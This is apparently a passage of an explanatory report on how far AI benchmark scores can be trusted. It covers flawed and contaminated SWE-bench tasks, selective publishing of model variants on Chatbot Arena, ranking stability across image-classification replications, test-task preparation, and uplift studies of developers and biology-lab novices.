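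The record of 80.9% was below OpenAI's ceiling of 83.6%, so it was no such warning sign. But leaked knowledge can distort comparisons between models at scores well below the ceiling. A model that solved 95% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score 79.4%. One that solved only 90% of the sound tasks but also passed 31 flawed ones, the number GPT-5.2 seems to have passed, would score 81.4%. A customer who trusted the leaderboard would then buy the model that is worse at programming.

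In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. If OpenAI's count of flawed tasks is right, the model must have passed at least 63% of them. That minimum drops to 39% if 10% of tasks are flawed, which is Epoch AI's upper estimate. If Epoch's lower estimate of 5% is right, the model could have reached that score without passing any flawed tasks.

Anthropic looked for memorisation and reported in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests, that it had found some. In one task the model's code contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference fix, though the model had also worked out and tested a solution of its own. To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted fix with the reference and estimate the probability that it was memorised. It then removed each task on which any of the compared models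 looked suspicious. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks on each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6, which had been 13.1 percentage points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points across the three versions.

This is good evidence that most of the improvement was real, especially as the model also did better on private tests, but much weaker evidence that memorisation didn't inflate the 93.9% score. The check looks largely for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that remembers only that a parameter should be called `edit_only` and writes the rest itself. As Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. Anthropic acknowledged that this could be expected if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

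### The replacement

In February, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both faults. They built the public part from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how companies can reuse the code, hoping that AI developers had kept that code out of their training data. They also had people rewrite the issues, list the requirements and, where necessary, name the functions that the tests would call, a step that would have prevented the fault in the pylint task.

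SWE-bench Pro seemed less contaminated. When OpenAI ran its probe on the benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise came from changes in how people ran the test. Deng and colleagues first reported 23.3% for GPT-5, the leader at the time, but a revised version of their paper reports 41.8% for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5's scores differed by 25 points between two scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. So as much as a third of the rise may not come from newer models.

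In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' failed attempts. AI agents then investigated each one, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

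The human-written requirements were not enough, and some introduced new errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The faults do not all push scores the same way:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
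|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the instructions left out | Too low |
| Instructions omit something that the tests check | Too low |
| Instructions point to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass | Too high |
| The model has seen the answer | Too high, and most useful on tasks with the first three faults |

A model can still pass a task whose tests are too lenient, so these tasks don't lower the highest score a model should be able to reach. The agents judged 27.4% of tasks broken, including 4.1% where lenient tests were the main problem. For the engineers, the figures were 34.1% and 9.4%. If the tasks with lenient tests count as passable, the highest score should be about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. The top score of 80.3% is higher, which implies that the model passed at least 15% to 20% of the other broken tasks,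 whose tests or instructions should have made it fail. It could have remembered the fixes, guessed well, or looked up the fixes in the project's history, as some models did.

The true number of lenient tests is probably higher. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes the tests doesn't count as a failure. Engineers never reviewed the other 445 tasks.

OpenAI blames the source material for the flaws. Programmers wrote the issues and tests for one another, with long discussions to fill in the gaps, and these materials don't always form a self-contained question. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. Outsiders can't easily correct the existing scores because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either 2026 audit, although it released all of its reviewers' ratings in 2024. If OpenAI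 identified the 82 flawed tasks, anyone could recalculate a model's score on the other 418.

### Saturation

Flawed tasks distort a benchmark most when scores are high. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to separate them, and flawed tasks make this happen sooner. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified in 2024, failing 334 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks made up at most a quarter of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks. Even if it passes 31 of the flawed ones, the other 51 make up more than half of its failures.

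A score of 80.9% was also only 2.7 points, or about 14 tasks, below OpenAI's ceiling, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Scores could still rise, but increasingly because models passed tasks that a good programmer without inside knowledge would fail. This is a form of extremal Goodhart, and it can happen without cheating, because a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best will tend to keep the one that has memorized more of Django.

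Saturation is a particular problem for forecasters. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had a method to convert Verified scores into the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The method gave 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The commenter had never published it because, without knowing where the benchmark saturates, the estimates "could really be anything".

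OpenAI went too far, though, when it wrote that improvements on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in software development. Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 by 82% to 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after Mythos Preview's training data cutoff, it scored 97.6% to the older model's 42.3%. The model that set the suspicious record really was much more capable, but nobody could tell how much more from its 13-point lead on Verified.

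Brand and Denain's more modest claim from 2025 has held up better. They wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. About 90% of Verified's tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A model that passes nearly all the sound ones can probably do such work, at least in well-known public projects like Django. Contamination makes the same score much less informative about unfamiliar private code, which is what most programmers work on.

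## Competition on public benchmarks: why scores mislead and rankings often hold

A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by using the score to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries two settings on a public test of 500 questions, and they score 80.2% and 79.8%. The team keeps the better one and tries another change. But the difference is only two questions, so the better setting may just happen to suit those two. After hundreds of choices like this, the model's design is fitted to that particular test, and the model will score higher on it than on new questions of the same kind.

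In an extreme case, total scores alone can help someone do well on a test they can't read. Suppose the test has 500 yes-or-no questions. The person submits random answers, looks at the score, and reverses every answer if the score is below 50%. Random guessing usually misses 50% by a little, so after this step each sheet matches the answer key on about 51.8% of questions on average. After 500 sheets, the person answers each question by majority vote among them. The final sheet should score about 79%, though the same person would get about 50% on new questions.

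No serious developer works like this, so it takes measurements to find out how much real scores suffer.

### Publishing only the best score

A company can get a similar boost in one step by testing many variants and publishing the highest score. Suppose it tests 27 variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 500 questions. Each score then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 83.6%, with the extra 3.6 points due entirely to luck.

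The gain is smaller if the variants tend to get the same questions right and wrong, as versions of one model usually do. If any two of them differ on only 25 of the 500 questions, the expected gain drops to about 1.4 points.

Meta did test 27 variants, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this website, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. To score the models, the site's operators assume that each has a strength *π* and that model *i* beats model *j* with probability *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). They find the strengths that best fit the votes and convert them to scores, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

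Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. Companies could see how their variants scored and didn't have to publish the ones that did worse. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

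How much this helps is disputed. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested a large effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. In a small test on the real site, they also entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

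LMArena's organisers rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, and that Singh and colleagues chose this value arbitrarily. They calculated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that this gain fades as new users vote on the published model.

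The 11 points are plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should score about 14 points too high. The gain from luck is larger when there are fewer votes. In the test with identical models, the scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points. New votes shrink the gain, but halving it takes as many new votes as old ones, and a launch announcement goes out on the first day, before those votes come in.

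LMArena also replied that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error. That is true, and it answers the charge that the site treats one model as two different ones, but not the complaint about selection, because picking the best score takes advantage of this kind of noise.

The organisers' best argument is that most of a large gain must come from the chosen variant being better, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is right if "better" means better at winning Arena votes. Whether the variant is also better for customers depends on how well votes track what customers need, and picking the top vote-winner from 27 variants relies more heavily on that match than picking from two.

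LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models also raises a question of fairness. LMArena says that the policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, but Singh and colleagues found that only a few companies made much use of this. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did agree to label scores "provisional" when a company has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the published model has 2,000 new votes.

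Companies also gain data, which is a more lasting advantage than luck. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the Arena. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copies' win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

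LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result doesn't transfer to the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings match the Arena's almost perfectly, but that match was measured before anyone in this experiment trained for the benchmark. Singh and colleagues also take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. That goes a bit too far, because a chatbot can become much more pleasant to use without gaining any of the academic knowledge that MMLU tests.

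### Rebuilding the tests

If years of competition had mostly fitted models to the quirks of famous test sets, the models should do badly on new questions, and the newest models' scores should drop the most. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this on ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10, two picture-classification benchmarks on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They collected new pictures from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran old and new models on the new pictures.

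Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress. But the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. The table shows some of the 60 or so ImageNet models.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
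| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Three things could cause such a drop. Developers may have fitted their models to the old pictures, the new pictures may be harder, or the new sample may be unlucky. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, luck should account for only about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues looked at the trend across models, which is close to a straight line:

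new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Because the slope was above 1, a 10-point lead on the old test became an 11-point lead on the new one. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so overfitting should have shrunk their lead, but it grew. The team concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

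The slope is less convincing evidence than the preserved order, because it depends on counting correct answers rather than errors. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much older model's doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. Measured by the relative increase in errors, the newer model's performance fell more. The order of the models is the same whether one counts correct answers or errors.

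Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test of overfitting. During a competition, entrants can check their progress repeatedly on one set of data, which determines a public ranking. The final ranking uses a separate, previously unused set. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle competitions are short compared with the time ImageNet has been in use, but each study makes up fairly well for the other's weaknesses.

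In both studies, though, the new data resembled the old. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They chose categories that don't overlap with ImageNet's and took the pictures from a crawl of the web. A program matched pictures to categories by their captions, and no one checked the matches, so many labels are wrong.

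They then took nine well-known designs, ranging from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. This tested the designs themselves, whereas Recht and colleagues had tested finished models. They set the same limit in advance on how much they could adjust each design's settings, because researchers who know the expected ranking might otherwise keep adjusting until they got it.

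The designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but each design's improvement relative to AlexNet was nearly identical on the two datasets (a correlation of 0.99). If the field had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, it would probably have picked the same winners.

This evidence has limits. Nine designs spread over a decade are easier to rank than nine released in the same month. Salaudeen and Hardt found that blurring and cropping the pictures reversed the order of two designs with very similar scores, and they cite earlier work in which rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller, older datasets. Much of the evidence also comes from a few researchers who often work together.

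### Why the order survives

Rankings can hold up because many errors affect all models alike. Suppose a benchmark has yes-or-no questions and a random share *e* of its answer key is wrong. A model with true accuracy *a* is marked correct when both it and the key are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher as long as less than half of the key is wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a stronger theoretical result. If labellers are unreliable, the best way to compare models is to collect only one label per item and spend the money saved on labelling more items.

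For the same reason, the choice of scoring rule seems to matter little to rankings. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels, yet *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that rankings are largely consistent whether a model gets one guess, five guesses, or credit for any plausible label.

Errors that affect models differently can still change the order. A model that has memorized leaked answers gains on its rivals, which is how the model that is worse at programming could rank higher in the SWE-bench example. A company that publishes the best of 27 variants similarly gains on a rival that submits one.

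Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Kaggle study and ImageNot, uses this evidence to defend benchmarks in general. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts most criticisms of them, including that they invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt adds that practitioners broke the one rule they had from statistics, which was to lock the test set away, by putting it on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone, yet its rankings still largely agree with ImageNet's. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, and that scores don't replicate even between similar datasets.

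This seems right for image classification in the 2010s, but Hardt does not think it carries over fully to language models.

### Unequal preparation

All the ImageNet competitors trained on the same million or so pictures, but language models train on huge crawls of the internet plus whatever else their developers add, and outsiders usually don't know what that includes. Developers can use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer who knows that buyers look at MMLU might include a lot of multiple-choice questions in the training data. This differs from contamination because none of the questions need to come from the test, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it cheating. But it gives one model an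 advantage that has little to do with how capable it is otherwise. Hardt compares it to a weaker student who has crammed harder for the exam.

The proposed correction is to fine-tune every model (train it a little further) on the same practice examples for the task before comparing the models. A model that was behind only because it had trained on few such questions should then catch up.

On MMLU, newer models had seemed to get more out of a given amount of training computation than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that old and new models followed the same curve once all the models were equally prepared for the test, so the apparent advance came mostly from preparation. This also affects claims about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models pass a certain size. They report that with equal preparation, such jumps largely vanish and MMLU accuracy starts to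 climb in much smaller models. Anyone who forecast more jumps from the original one would have been extrapolating partly from the effects of test preparation.

Fine-tuning each model for a benchmark before testing it also makes different benchmarks agree more. Benchmarks of supposedly similar skills often rank models in contradictory ways. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without this fine-tuning. According to a summary on the site Papernotes, it raised the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better for roughly one pair in four without the fine-tuning, and one in eight with it.

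After fine-tuning the models, Zhang and colleagues could also describe the whole table of scores quite well with a single number for each model and one for each benchmark. This resembles the general factor that earlier researchers found in leaderboard scores, and the same doubt applies, because agreement among benchmarks does not prove that they are accurate. Fine-tuning may reveal ability the models already had, or it may turn every benchmark into a test of how quickly a model learns from examples.

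Fine-tuning needs practice examples, which many benchmarks don't have. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a variant that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training data. It made the rankings on two sets of maths word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely. The researchers also checked it on held-out questions, since any method that adapts a model at test time might overfit to the test. Outsiders would still need permission to adjust closed models, which many developers won't give.

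According to Zhang and colleagues, the corrected ranking shows what models could achieve after adaptation, while direct testing remains useful for judging them as they would be deployed. A firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should therefore prefer the corrected ranking, but a firm that will use the model unchanged should care about how it performs on the firm's own work. An insurer, for example, can't rely on a model's direct MMLU score if the developer prepared the model for MMLU and not for insurance claims.

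### Combining many tasks

ImageNet tested one task, but people now expect a language model to do almost anything, so leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking, even though the tasks rank models differently. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats such a benchmark as an election, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. Arrow's theorem from voting theory then applies to benchmarks that combine rankings. With three or more models, no rule for combining the tasks' rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the order of two models should depend only on how the tasks rank those two.

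For example, suppose a leaderboard has five tasks and sorts models by their average rank. A beats B on three tasks, and B beats A on two. Then somebody adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but beats A on the other two.

| Model | Rank on three tasks | Rank on two tasks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
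| B, after C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is the worst of the three.

Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but changing a task's difficulty can then change the overall ranking, even if each task still ranks the models in the same order. If model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 6 on another, A has the higher average. Replacing the first task with an easier version on which A leads by only 5 points gives B the higher average.

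In experiments on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. Benchmark builders want varied tasks because a broad claim needs broad evidence, but that variety makes the overall ranking less stable. Giving every model the same preparation might ease this trade-off, since some of the differences between task rankings seem to come from models having been trained for different tasks. Where models do have different strengths, a single ranking can't show them, and a buyer is better off looking at the few tasks that resemble the job.

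### How close is the system to the goal?

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show how often the best program will be wrong, which many people want to learn from a benchmark. A hospital that has already decided to buy software for reading X-rays can do well with a reliable ranking, but a hospital still deciding whether any program is good enough to use also needs the error rate. The best design was right about 85% of the time on ImageNet and about 60% on ImageNot. For a job that requires 80%, that design would be good enough judging by ImageNet but not by ImageNot, even though the designs rank in the same order on both.

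The replication studies provide evidence for slightly more than the ranking of models. Relative improvements also carried over to ImageNot, so it may be reasonable to expect a design that greatly reduced errors on one large benchmark to bring a substantial improvement on another. But we can infer little from progress since an earlier model about how much improvement is still needed.

Comparing a new model with a known one partly solves this problem. If the hospital knows from years of use how often an older program errs on its patients, and a newer program beats the older one on several benchmarks after equal preparation, the newer one will probably do at least as well on those patients. The same reasoning gives some reassurance about a model that ranks below one already in wide use without causing harm. It doesn't work for the most capable new models, because no model whose behaviour is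 already known ranks above them.

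## The gap between passing a test and doing useful work

To find out how far a score overstates a model's usefulness, researchers have to measure both on the same work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in March 2026 by asking maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge code changes that models had written for the benchmark.

### What maintainers would merge

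Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which. A maintainer either accepted each change or asked for more work and gave the main reason.

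The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had once merged all of them. METR attributed much of this to subjective judgement and treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' average adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their average test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, an adjusted rate of about 34%.

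METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human-written changes, that figure could easily be 13 points too high or too low, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, where one maintainer made every decision.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found overly narrow tests in nearly 10% of the benchmark's tasks, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than METR's estimate.

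Some changes were rejected only for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely moved, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. The next improvement, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was mostly in quality, which the tests don't measure.

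The gap makes a large difference for forecasters. METR estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this evidence is much weaker, with a standard error of 5.5 points. If the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. So the study doesn't show whether the gap is widening.

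METR doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

### Do developers work faster with AI?

A gap of this size can remove most of the benefit of using a model. Suppose a maintainer needs 60 minutes to write a fix and 15 minutes to review one from a model, and starts from scratch whenever the model's fix isn't good enough. If 58% of the model's fixes are good enough, the average time is 15 + 0.42 × 60, or about 40 minutes, which saves a third. If only 33% are good enough, the average is about 55 minutes, which saves 8%. At that lower rate, the maintainer saves nothing if each review takes 20 minutes.

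METR had measured the time directly a year earlier in an uplift study, an experiment that compares people working with AI to people working without it. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most small enough to finish in an hour or two. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. METR (2026), an update on the work, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

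At the time, the best models could solve roughly half of the issues on SWE-bench Verified. An employer would not have learned from that score, or from the developers' own impressions, that AI was slowing them down. But the result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who already knew their code very well.

AI's current effect on such developers is much less clear. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

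METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, possibly partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

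Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each by hand but only 2 hours each with AI. Using AI then reduces the total from 80 hours to 44. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no effect. METR says the bias is limited because the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but a few missing tasks can matter a lot if they are long.

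The original trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back large, open-ended tasks, and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The blogger TFD (2026) found some sign in the second trial's data that this matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but nobody can calculate the speed-up on tasks that developers never submitted.

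Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust their answers. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, since they concern different people and value isn't the same as speed. Self-reports have since become more extreme. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff at Anthropic estimated in October 2026 that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR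 treated as very weak evidence.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

People who use models for coding can usually judge the answers, but biology safety tests are often about people who can't. Governments and AI companies worry that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and models' scores on biology tests have added to this concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

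*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with some safety filters turned off. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

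The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had outscored experts on a written test, but they gave novices no significant advantage in completing these tasks.

That result does not rule out an advantage from AI. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it to 2.6 times as high.

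Less strict measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached all but one of them. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

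The difference between the test scores and the laboratory results has two main explanations. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong. The models also made mistakes, particularly in the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to pick up by watching. The AI group's opinion of AI fell during the study, while people in the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

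People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more AI use alone might not have changed the result, though better use might have. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture to them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills are all improving.

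### The trouble with uplift studies

An uplift study is usually closer to the real goal than a benchmark, because it measures what people accomplish instead of what a model can answer. But it is slow and expensive, and its results go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the laboratory trial, and the results came out six months after the trial ended.

It is also hard to maintain a comparison group that works without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that people in this group may use AI at home or get help from participants who have it, and that ordinary search engines now contain AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the study's devices. Only 4 of the 76 people in the group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. METR had a harder problem because developers refused to join the group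 without AI. As AI spreads, the people still willing to work without it will become less typical.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal significance tests don't make sense for these studies, which should describe in detail how AI changes people's work instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since its step-by-step record was much more informative than the number of people who finished everything. But an AI company must still decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and a detailed description of a few volunteers can't show whether their success was luck. A larger study can record the same detail and also measure success rates more reliably.

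### What benchmarks leave out

Coding benchmarks usually include exact instructions for the model. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model must produce a faster version of a software library. The instructions specify which features to leave out, how the hidden tests will measure speed, and that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast. A real user is more likely to ask for something faster and leave the rest to the programmer.

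Benchmark tasks are clearly described partly because vague ones would make the test unfair. OpenAI, for example, filtered vaguely described issues out of SWE-bench. But Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Public Dataset)* points out that real developers have to deal with such issues. Developers can ask the person who reported a bug what they meant, and a reviewer can tell them if they misunderstood. Most benchmarks include no such people, so they can't test whether a model would ask a sensible question or respond well to criticism.

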